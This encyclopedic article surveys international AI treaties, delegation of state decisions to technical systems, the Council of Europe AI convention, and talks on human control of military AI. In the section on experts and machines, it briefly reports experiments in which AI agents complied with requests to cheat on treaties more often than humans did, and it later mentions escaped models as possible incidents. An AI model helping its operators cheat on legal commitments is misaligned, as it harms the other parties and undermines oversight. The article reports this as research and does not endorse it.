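# International AI treaties and whether states can be bound to decisions made by technical systems

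## How states bind themselves, and how much they can hand over

An international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) is a written agreement in which states accept legal duties about how they, or the companies on their territory, build and use AI systems. A few exist, and many more are drafts or proposals. Most leave decisions with governments, as treaties usually have. Some designs would instead let a sensor network, a formula, a chip or an AI model settle matters that ministers and diplomats settle now. Whether states can bind themselves to such results depends partly on law and partly on incentives. In every case, it matters what is being decided, who or what decides it, whether a state can refuse the outcome, and why anyone would accept it.

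### Joining a treaty and leaving it

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, sets out the general rules. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. A companion convention of 1986 adds agreements with international organisations. A document is a treaty only if the parties intended it to create legal rights and duties. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* includes two declarations among its examples. The British-Chinese declaration on Hong Kong of 1984 is a treaty, while the Rio Declaration of 1992 records aspirations and is not legally binding.

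States deliberately make agreements that fail that test often enough that the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body on international law, is drafting conclusions about non-binding agreements. The provisional definition in Fife's *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (2026) covers a written agreement that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. The words "as such" leave room for indirect legal effects. Some members of the drafting committee pointed out that a non-binding text can still be evidence of how states interpret a treaty they have already joined.

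A state usually joins a treaty in two steps. Its representative signs, and later the state ratifies, which expresses its consent to the treaty's obligations. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* describes the interval as time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a signatory must meanwhile refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join. A state that never signed may be able to accede, which has the same effect as ratifying. The treaty enters into force on whatever terms it sets, often a minimum number of ratifications. If it sets none, Article 24 requires the consent of every state that negotiated it. Some treaties, called framework conventions, lay down general duties and institutions and leave the detailed rules to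 later agreements, as the 1985 convention on the ozone layer left them to the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

A state can also join a treaty with reservations, which are unilateral statements, made on signing or ratifying, that exclude or change the effect of some provision for that state. Article 19 rules out reservations that the treaty prohibits or that are incompatible with its object and purpose. Under Article 20, every party must accept a reservation before it takes effect if few states negotiated the treaty and each joined only on the understanding that all would apply the whole text. This rule could matter for a treaty among a small group of AI powers.

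Once a treaty is in force, Article 26 obliges the parties to perform it in good faith, a principle known as *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"). A state cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to perform, with a narrow exception for cases where its consent manifestly breached a fundamental domestic rule on who may conclude treaties. This exception is one way constitutional limits on handing over power can matter. States outside the treaty have no obligations under it unless they agree to them.

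Leaving a treaty is harder than joining one, but how hard depends mostly on how the treaty is drafted. Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties permits withdrawal under the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no provision for ending it or withdrawing, Article 56 bars withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A state withdrawing on either of those grounds must give twelve months' notice. A serious breach by one party may entitle others to suspend or end the treaty. Article 62 lets a state leave because of a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, it removes an essential basis of their consent, and it radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform.

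Russia's invasion of Ukraine has tested these rules in the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines. The convention allows withdrawal on six months' notice, but a state at war stays bound until the war ends. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice, citing the invasion. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, counts this as the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Ukraine could not withdraw because it was at war, so it announced a suspension, which the other parties rejected. In the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026), Robert Kolb, a professor of international law in Geneva, reviews the possible legal grounds and finds only one arguable, a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention. He notes that no international tribunal has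 found such a change since the Vienna Convention came into force.

Arms control treaties tend to be easier to leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) finds that several earlier agreements let a party withdraw over "extraordinary events" that endanger its supreme interests. Drafters of AI limits would probably have to consider such a clause too. The United States used one to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea invoked the equivalent clause of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many parties still do not recognise its departure.

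### The commitment problem

Ratifying a treaty makes it unlawful for a state to cheat, but no authority above states can compel it to comply. This lack of enforcement leads to the security dilemma, which *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) traces through the work of the political scientists John Herz and Robert Jervis. Each state arms for its own safety, its rivals do the same in response, and all end up less secure. This can persist even when every state involved prefers peace.

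*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assigns payoffs to the AI version, in which two countries each choose whether to pause work on more capable AI or to advance. Each cell below lists country A's payoff, then country B's.

| | B pauses | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A advances** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The figures combine the value of surviving, the extra value of strategic control, the cost of development, and the chance of catastrophe, which is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Gan acknowledges that no evidence fixes the values of survival and control, but only the order of the four payoffs matters for the dilemma. A does better by advancing whether B pauses (3.2 against 2.5) or advances (1.0 against 0.6). The same is true for B, so both advance and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both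 paused. A signed promise to pause changes none of these figures unless breaking it carries a penalty.

Suppose both countries install a mechanism at the outset that makes it impossible for either to advance. This eliminates three of the four cells. The countries then only have to choose between joining, which gives each of them 2.5, and an open race, which gives each of them 1.0. Both have reason to join, and neither has to guess what the other's next government will want. The mechanism must bind both at once, because if it bound only A, B would advance and A would get 0.6.

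Giving up an option can make someone better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates this with two poachers. One chases an antelope towards the other, who waits with a truck and promises to share the proceeds. The promise is worthless, because the truck driver can leave with the antelope and the partner, also a poacher, can hardly call the police. If the partner first fits the truck with an alarm that only she can switch off, the driver has to wait for her. The driver wants the alarm because the partner wouldn't agree to the hunt without it.

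The restriction works only if others can see it and it stays in place. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, which the same entry discusses, the Soviet Union builds a machine that retaliates automatically but keeps it secret, so it deters no one and still destroys the world. *Conditional Recall* (2025), which credits the economist Thomas Schelling with showing that fewer options can be an advantage, discusses a case closer to AI, in which players commit by showing each other the computer programs that will act for them. This can work in theory, but it fails if nobody can fully inspect the code or if its owner can change it after the inspection.

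Verification can also make cheating less attractive without removing the option. It involves collecting and checking evidence that states are keeping an agreement. In Gan's game, a country whose cheating is discovered in time gets only the race payoff of 1.0, because its rival resumes development. If the probability of timely discovery is *p*, the expected payoff from cheating is 1.0 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*), which falls to 2.5, the payoff from honest pausing, when *p* reaches about 32 per cent. That requirement is surprisingly modest, but an attempt at the threshold would still succeed about two times in three, and a government worried about a single catastrophic breakout may want a much higher chance of discovery.

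A pause also becomes harder to sustain over time, because the stock of computing power keeps growing and a country that cheats later can catch up faster. In Gan's example, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause but under 6 after two years. Cheating must then be detected sooner, which costs more, and neither country will pay more than it gains from cooperating. On Gan's illustrative figures, a voluntary pause stops being sustainable after about 19 months. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) is more optimistic about monitoring, arguing that if one party to a verified agreement suddenly defects, the other can respond just as suddenly, which makes a large lead difficult to build.

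All of this assumes that the injured state will respond. In the AI game it will, because racing late (1.0) is better for it than waiting (0.6). Early theorists of nuclear deterrence worried about the opposite case, in which a leader whose country is already in ruins gains nothing by retaliating and so cannot credibly threaten to. An automatic response makes most sense in that case, and is also most frightening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry casts doubt on whether the Cold War was ever a single-shot dilemma of this kind. Rivals who meet repeatedly have reputations to protect, which makes their commitments credible as long as no single round offers too large a prize. Much of the disagreement between people who think ordinary treaties would be enough and those who want automatic enforcement is about whether advanced AI is such a prize.

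### Four degrees of handing over

Delegation means giving another body or system the power to make a decision one would otherwise make oneself. Delegation to technical systems comes in degrees.

| Degree | What the system does | What it takes to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Informing | Supplies a finding to people who decide | Deciding otherwise |
| 2. Triggering | Produces a finding that sets off a consequence unless people stop it | Stopping it in time, with enough votes |
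| 3. Limiting | Prevents a state's own machines from doing certain things | Altering or replacing the machines |
| 4. Deciding | Gives a ruling that the state has promised to obey | Breaking the promise, or leaving the treaty |

An AI treaty might set a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a rule applies. If sensors in a data centre indicate that a training run has crossed it, the technical system could play different roles. It could inform governments, which would then argue about what the reading means. It could trigger a halt to chip exports to the country hosting the data centre after thirty days, unless a council votes to continue them. It could instead impose a limit, with the chips blocking the excess computation. Or an AI model could assess the evidence and determine whether a violation took place, with every party having agreed in advance to accept the answer.

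The same sensors could be used in every case. Only the treaty text and what the sensors are connected to would differ, so a technology's sophistication is a poor guide to its authority. For example, a thermometer reading can trigger a consequence under a treaty that lets the most capable AI model do no more than write memos.

Moving up the table does not always bind a state more tightly. A government that has promised to obey a ruling can still ignore it, with legal and diplomatic consequences, while a government whose chips will not run cannot fix that by changing policy alone. In the triggering case, human control, meaning that a person makes or can stop a given decision, may exist only on paper if the deadline is short or if stopping the consequence requires unanimity.

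### Experts and machines

States have long given authority to technical bodies made up of specialists, such as inspectors, scientists and the staff of a permanent secretariat. A technical system differs from these bodies because a sensor network, formula, chip, program or AI model, rather than a group of people, produces the finding or action.

Governments are uneasy about being bound even by the decisions of human experts. Finke considers a council of AI safety experts whose approval states would need before relaxing a limit on AI development. Governments might disagree with the council about how to weigh mass unemployment against the danger of AI out of human control, or might be more or less cautious than its members. They would then see the council as a limit on their sovereignty and be less willing to join the treaty. Finke therefore recommends that a new organisation propose the conditions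 for relaxing a limit and that the parties themselves agree to them.

Some of the ordinary checks on officials don't apply to machines. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) that refuse to break a designated treaty. The article lists what restrains human staff from helping their state cheat. Many would have moral objections, some would leak to the press, and others would fear prosecution, foreign sanctions or the end of a career. Few of these restraints apply to an AI agent built only to follow instructions. The article cites experiments in which machine agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than human agents did. The same obedience makes the proposal attractive, since an agent with a built-in treaty constraint might keep to it when an official under pressure would not. But the constraint has to come from the design,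 which shifts authority towards whoever writes, tests and updates the system.

### Three kinds of legitimacy

A decision is legitimate when people or states have good reason to accept it, even if they dislike it. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy in his work on European government, and Vivien Schmidt later added a third.

*Input* legitimacy comes from who took part in a decision, as when a parliament votes to ratify a treaty. Much of international law's legitimacy comes from state consent more generally. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that a text negotiated by publicly authorised governments has a better initial claim to guide AI systems than a code written by a private company, though countries outside the treaty may still think it unjust.

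*Throughput* legitimacy, Schmidt's addition, comes from a decision-making process that is open, accountable and fair to those it affects. Under Article 65 of the Vienna Convention, a state that wants to leave a treaty because circumstances have changed must notify the other parties, give its reasons and, except in cases of special urgency, allow at least three months for objections. The other parties may accept that the process was proper even if they resent the departure.

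*Output* legitimacy rests on results. The Montreal Protocol has it in abundance, having phased out ozone-depleting chemicals with nearly every country taking part.

A technical system can produce good results through a weak process, especially if it gives no reasons that anyone can contest. Consent is also complicated, because a parliament that ratifies a treaty approves a rule, and perhaps a particular machine, years before the machine makes most of its findings. If engineers later retrain the model or recalibrate the sensors, the system may no longer be the one the parliament approved.

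## The Council of Europe convention on AI

The Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union (EU), calls its framework convention on AI the first legally binding international treaty in the field. The Council of Europe (2024) opened the convention for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It deals with what AI systems do to people, for example when a welfare office or an immigration service uses one. No provision allows a technical system to settle a matter between governments. In late October 2026, the convention did not yet bind any government because too few signatories had ratified it.

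### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The Dutch Treaty Database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification as of 23 October 2026. Fifteen of the signatories are member states: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The others are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States, Uruguay and the EU, none of whose member countries has signed separately.

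The only ratification is the EU's, which the Council of Europe (2026) recorded at a meeting of ministers in Chișinău on 15 May 2026. Because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from member states. The convention therefore needs four more ratifications, and it enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the last of them. If that one arrived in mid-December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027. Until then, the signatories owe one another little more than the interim duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

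Some secondary accounts misstate the convention's status. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) reported that the United Kingdom, France and Norway had ratified the convention and that it would enter into force on 1 November 2025. France has not signed it. At the end of September 2025, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* (Wahl, 2025) still listed the five ratifications as an unmet condition for entry into force.

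### What the convention covers

Article 2 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The treaty's non-binding explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) contrasts such systems with simpler software that only executes rules written by people. A model trained on old benefit files to spot likely overpayments therefore falls within the definition. A formula that officials wrote themselves probably falls outside it, even if it causes more harm.

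Each party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, including contractors. For companies acting on their own account, the state can either apply the convention's principles and duties or take "other appropriate measures", which the text does not define. According to the explanatory report, these measures need not include legislation and can be voluntary. The state declares its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it at any time. Either way, it must address the risks that companies' AI systems create.

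Three parties or signatories had filed declarations on companies by October 2026. Norway will apply the treaty's principles and duties to companies, while Ukraine opted for other appropriate measures. The EU declared that it will apply the principles and duties to companies that market or use AI systems in the EU, by implementing the AI Act, its 2024 law on AI. The EU can amend that law by itself, so if it loosened the Act, it would also change how it performs the treaty, and the other parties would have no vote. The treaty's object and purpose would still limit such changes. Other parties don't have to copy the Act, because each can choose how to address companies under the treaty, although the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, wrote after the first signatures that "Europe's AI Act is going global", as Agence Europe reported in *European Union among first signatories of Council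 of Europe’s Framework Convention*.

The convention does not cover defence at all. The drafters took the wording of this exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's remit. A state also does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that they respect international law and its own democratic institutions. If a system has both security and civilian uses, the civilian uses stay covered, and so does ordinary police work as long as national security is not at stake. But the convention provides for no outside body to check a state's claim that national security is at stake.

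Babická and Giacomin (2024), two lawyers at the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organisation, object to exempting a whole category of activity in advance. Their paper, *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, contrasts this with the usual approach of the European Court of Human Rights, which is to ask whether a particular restriction on rights is lawful, necessary and proportionate. Existing human rights law still applies to the exempt systems, but people lose whatever the convention would have added, such as documentation and risk assessment.

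Research and development is also exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Babická and Giacomin object that this rules out an early check on the technology. The drafters reply that once a system is released, its design should comply too, but by then the design is finished. A compute threshold would apply while a very powerful model is still in training. At that stage, a state would owe little under the convention beyond sharing information about risks.

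### What states must do

Most of the duties require each party to "adopt or maintain" measures towards some goal. The goal of Article 8 is adequate transparency and oversight, including ways to identify AI-generated content. The goal of Article 9 is accountability, which the drafters explain as the ability to trace harm back to particular people or organisations. Because a state may "maintain" measures it already has, its existing laws can be enough. Administrative guidance without legal force can also count as a measure. The drafters intended only to make sure that existing human rights apply to AI, not to create new ones.

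Article 16 is more specific about risk. It requires states to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks of AI systems throughout their use, with written records. Where appropriate, these measures include testing a system before its first use and considering the views of people whose rights it may affect. Each state must also assess whether it needs a moratorium or ban on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each state decides what is incompatible, so a state that makes the assessment in good faith and bans nothing can still comply. The drafters reserve bans for unacceptable risks and want states to review each ban so that they can lift it once the risk has fallen.

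It is hard to tell when a state would be in breach of the convention. The explanatory report treats the general duty to protect human rights as an obligation of result, meaning that states choose their methods but must achieve the outcome. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, finds this confusing. Harm alone never proves a violation of human rights law, because courts also consider whether the state knew or should have known of the risk, could have prevented the harm, and could reasonably have been expected to do so.

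### One welfare decision

Suppose a city hires a company to run a model trained on past benefit cases. The model scores a woman's housing benefit as a high risk for overpayment, a caseworker glances at the score and her file, and the city stops her payments. Assume the convention is in force and her country has ratified it.

The convention applies whatever her country declared about companies, because the company works under contract for a public authority. Before the city launched the model, the state's measures under Article 16 should have led someone to assess and record how wrong scores would affect claimants. The drafters list the distribution of welfare benefits among the uses of AI whose social effects states should consider. Article 10 requires measures against discrimination, which would matter if, for example, the old cases reflected years of closer scrutiny of immigrants.

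Once the payments stop, Article 14 is her main protection. Her state must have measures to ensure that relevant information about the model is recorded, that she has enough information to contest the decision, and that she can complain to a competent authority. But the duty to keep records covers only systems that could "significantly affect" human rights, and the duty to help her contest the decision applies only if the model made it or "substantially informed" it. Under the explanatory report, the state decides what both phrases mean. The city could argue that the caseworker made the decision and that the score was one item in the file. Stoyanova objects to the first threshold in particular, because human rights law normally requires a remedy for even minor interferences.

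Article 15 adds that a person whose rights an AI system significantly affects must have effective procedural guarantees. The convention's explanatory report gives human oversight as the main example, including a review before or after the decision. Reviewers should have the competence, training and authority for the task, and where appropriate the system should have built-in limits that it cannot override. This is the closest the convention and its report come to requiring human control, but the report is not binding.

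She may never learn that a model was involved. States must "seek to ensure", as appropriate, that people interacting with an AI system know that it is not a human. This would cover a chatbot on the city's website but probably not a score calculated in the background. Stoyanova finds no clear duty to tell people that an office has used AI in their case.

Enforcement is mostly domestic. Article 26 requires each state to have at least one independent and impartial mechanism to oversee compliance, with the powers and resources it needs. This could be a data protection authority, an equality body, or a function within a government body if it is independent enough of those it oversees. The convention does not require this body to have the power to restore a person's payments or switch off the model. Stoyanova points out that the Council of Europe's modernised data protection convention goes further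 by giving supervisory authorities the power to rule on violations and impose administrative sanctions.

Her best hope is probably an ordinary court. National courts have already ruled on automated decisions under existing human rights law. If her country is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, she could eventually go to the European Court of Human Rights. When Stoyanova wrote in 2025, that court had not ruled on harm from an AI system. But it regularly uses other Council of Europe treaties to interpret rights, so the AI convention could help her indirectly. A claimant in Canada or Japan could not go to that court.

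### The Conference of the Parties

The convention creates only one international body, a Conference of the Parties made up of government representatives. Each state must report to the Conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it applies the convention to public authorities and companies. The Conference can discuss problems, recommend interpretations, propose amendments and help states settle disputes amicably. The Council of Europe says the Conference's findings and recommendations "help to ensure States' compliance".

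The Conference has few means of dealing with a state that ignores its recommendations. They are not binding, although the drafters expect states to take them into account in good faith. The Conference has no inspectors and cannot fine a state or order it to stop using a system. The woman in the example has no right to complain to it. When two states disagree about the convention, they must seek a peaceful settlement by means they choose, so neither can use the convention to force the other before a court. The Conference may restrict the participation of a state that has lost its membership of the Council of Europe for serious human rights violations, but the convention has no equivalent penalty for misusing AI.

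The Conference also cannot tighten the rules by itself. The Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, must approve any amendment, and then every party must accept it. A state can leave at any time with a little over three months' notice, compared with the Vienna Convention's default of twelve months. The convention permits only one reservation, for federal states whose central governments lack power over some of the subject matter, but its duties are so flexible that few states would need another.

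### Loopholes and wider membership

Critics soon pointed to the convention's weak enforcement. Lawyers at the firm Bird & Bird told Computer Weekly that they saw only a vague reporting mechanism, which they expected to limit the convention's effect (*UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights*). Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group argued in the same article that an opt-in treaty is not especially binding. But all treaties are opt-in, so the lawyers' complaint is more serious.

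The negotiators had stronger options in front of them. Stoyanova compared the final text with drafts published from June 2022 onwards.

| Subject | Early drafts | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Same scope for public and private actors | Each state chooses how to address private actors |
| Use by public authorities | Legal basis, plus a check that the use is necessary and proportionate | General duty of consistency with human rights |
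| Human review | A right of the affected person | "Effective procedural guarantees", with human review as an example in the explanatory report |
| Risk | Separate levels, with bans for unacceptable risks | No levels; each state assesses the need for bans |
| National supervision | Authorities whose procedures could lead to a ban | "Mechanisms" with no stated power to ban |

It is unclear why the negotiators made these changes, because the positions of individual states remain confidential. Civil society and industry sent 68 representatives as observers, but the drafting sessions were closed to them, and some campaigners blamed the United States for their exclusion. This secrecy is an awkward weakness in the throughput legitimacy of a treaty about transparency and accountability.

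Before the negotiations began, a 2020 feasibility study for the Council of Europe gave three reasons for a framework convention: detailed rules might be premature, rigid ones might obstruct innovation, and states would be more willing to join a looser text. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* treats the exemptions as a compromise usually needed to satisfy many nations. States can add stricter agreements later, as they did for the ozone layer, and advocates of a UN framework convention on AI hope to take the same approach.

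Detailed rules can also have loopholes. Stoyanova gives the example of an AI system that helps officials examine asylum claims. The AI Act lists asylum as a sensitive area, but the system can still avoid the "high-risk" label if, for instance, it performs only a "narrow procedural task" and does not profile people. She therefore argues that the convention's lack of risk levels need not mean weaker protection. This is a reasonable defence of general wording, but it does not explain why a person affected by a decision had to lose the right to human review.

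Five countries outside the Council of Europe have signed the convention, which would not have happened with a purely European text. But as of late October 2026, after more than two years, no state had ratified it. According to media reports that Babická and Giacomin cite, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel pressed for the convention to leave out the private sector. All four have signed, but by the same date none had declared how it would deal with companies.

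## Agreements to keep military decisions with humans

The Council of Europe convention does not cover defence, so governments discuss military AI elsewhere. In those discussions, they mostly promise to keep certain decisions with people rather than delegate them. China and the United States have made such promises at leaders' meetings, and the 128 parties to a UN-backed weapons convention are working on a text about autonomous weapons. These efforts have not yet produced a treaty. Governments also find it much easier to agree that a human should be in control than to agree on what the human has to do.

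### China and the United States

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the first promise in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, both leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and China's account of the meeting included the same point. Although hardly anyone would argue for the opposite, it took some effort to agree on the sentence because Beijing often suspects that American proposals for reducing risk are attempts to hold China back.

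The Lima wording covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, not anything that comes before it. If an AI model wrongly detected incoming missiles in satellite data, and the president believed the warning and ordered a launch, the commitment would still be met because a human controlled the decision.

In September 2026 Xi visited Donald Trump in Washington. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) adds that the White House planned a follow-up exchange for November, and that Xi spoke of keeping AI development "always under human control". This aim is vaguer and much broader than the one in Lima.

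A channel lets officials tell each other about an incident but does not require them to. A duty to notify would first need a definition of "AI-related incident", since the term could cover an escaped model, a cyberattack by an AI agent or a drone straying over a border.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The public wording of their agreement comes from the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who described it on television on 20 November. As quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). He then narrowed this to "major military actions", and later said that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved".

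These versions differ in scope, and none defines "major". "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since an officer told of a strike a minute beforehand is involved in it but does not necessarily control it. Taken literally, Bessent's first version lets the machine make the decision with a person involved. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

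| | Lima, November 2024 | Washington, September 2026 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Use of nuclear weapons | AI-related incidents and crisis communications | Major military operations |
| What humans do | Control the decision | Talk to each other | Take some part |
| Public form | Each government's account of the meeting | Announcements by both governments | A minister's account in an interview |
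| Legal force | Political promise | Political promise | Political promise |
| Outside checks | None | None | None |

Nothing in the three suggests that the leaders meant to create legal duties, so none passes the Vienna Convention's test for a treaty. A later president could drop any of them without giving notice.

### Perimeter

As far as is known, the Soviet Union came closer than any other state to automating the decision that Biden and Xi reserved for humans. Its Perimeter system, which entered service in 1985, was a response to the fear that a surprise attack would kill the country's leaders before they could order retaliation. Accounts differ on how automatic it was. The best known is David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on interviews with people who worked on the system.

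On that account, the leadership had to switch Perimeter on during a crisis. The system then looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and checked whether its links to the military command still worked. If it found explosions and the links had failed, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would fly over the country broadcasting launch orders to the missiles in their silos. Soviet planners had considered and rejected a version with no officers in the bunker.

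Valery Yarynich, an officer who had worked on Perimeter, defended it as a protection against haste. A leader who received an ambiguous warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. This is a serious argument for an automatic response. But Moscow kept the system secret, so it could not deter anyone. The American analyst Bruce Blair described it publicly only in 1993. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said it was still on duty.

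Perimeter would arguably satisfy the Lima wording, since officers in the bunker would have made the final decision. But they would have made it when their superiors appeared to be dead and they had little information beyond the machine's findings. The wording does not specify which human must decide or what that person must be able to check.

Russia is not part of the Lima statement and has resisted similar language in multilateral talks. In 2025 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged every nuclear-armed state to agree that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) describes how the United States, China and Russia are all modernising their arsenals. The question of human control will therefore come up again as their equipment changes.

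### Draft rules for autonomous weapons

The UN talks on weapons that find and attack targets by themselves take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework treaty from the early 1980s with separate protocols on particular weapons. The convention's parties decide by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a decision. A group of governmental experts has led the talks since 2017.

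*Rolling text* (December 2025), a draft by the GGE on LAWS, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still counts if a person set the target's parameters beforehand, or if people use it only to damage objects.

States disagreed over the wording of that description. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping "lethal", while most states wanted to delete it. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to require all three functions, partly to keep guided missiles out of the talks. Most others thought "identify" was unnecessary because selecting a target already involves identifying it.

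The draft follows a two-tier approach that has gained support in recent years. The first tier prohibits systems that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. States could not use a system whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires. Using such weapons would already be unlawful, so the ban on use adds little. The draft goes slightly further by also prohibiting states from manufacturing, stockpiling or transferring them, except in small numbers for training and countermeasures.

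All other autonomous weapons fall into the second tier, which lets states use them under "context-appropriate human judgement and control". For example, a commander might restrict a tank-hunting drone to a five-kilometre square, half an hour and two strikes. The drone would select which tanks to hit, but it should not be able to change those limits significantly without human involvement, and someone should be able to deactivate it in time. The draft mostly uses "should" for these measures, which is weaker than the language of its bans.

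The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants tighter limits. In a working paper submitted in August, the ICRC (2026) recommends banning systems that target people directly. It would let other systems attack only objects that are military by nature, such as a tank but not a house that soldiers are using.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after large changes on the last day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text behind closed doors. They removed requirements that weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", that users consider ethics, and that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack. Human Rights Watch found that references to explainability and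 traceability were also removed. The report still states that control and human judgement are necessary to comply with the law.

The people who had agreed to the text judged it differently. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, called it a monumental result when he presented it to the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties. Austria's delegate said there that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, but still thought the agreed elements were a solid basis for negotiating a protocol.

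### Votes in New York and a veto in Geneva

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and most of its members support rules. In December 2025 it called on the convention's parties to complete their work "with a view to future negotiations". According to Bruun and colleagues, 164 states voted in favour and six against (Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States), with seven abstentions, including China's. A second resolution, on military AI more broadly, passed by 167 votes to five, with five abstentions. The United States had supported both resolutions' predecessors in 2024. In 2025 it objected that the second resolution could lead towards a global governance regime, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

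These majorities could not decide the matter in Geneva. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal's wording changed in the last days. By Thursday evening its main verbs were in square brackets. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared on the screen, though nobody seemed sure what that was. At around two on Saturday morning the offer was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by half past three.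 Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the final wording supports his account.

The conference agreed that the experts would "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. The parties will not decide whether it is binding until drafting ends, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the agreement a significant step forward. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it an achievement but allowed that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

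Consensus gives every state the power to refuse, which is usually what makes a treaty legitimate. It also lets one or two states limit what the others can agree among themselves, at least in that forum. In September, the UN turned off its cameras and observers had to leave during the crucial session. The American and Russian delegations each had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number in many other delegations. Smaller delegations struggled to keep up, according to Tan's (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*.

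Supporters could take the subject to the General Assembly or negotiate outside the UN, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. A treaty made that way could be stronger, but the leading developers of autonomous weapons would probably not join.

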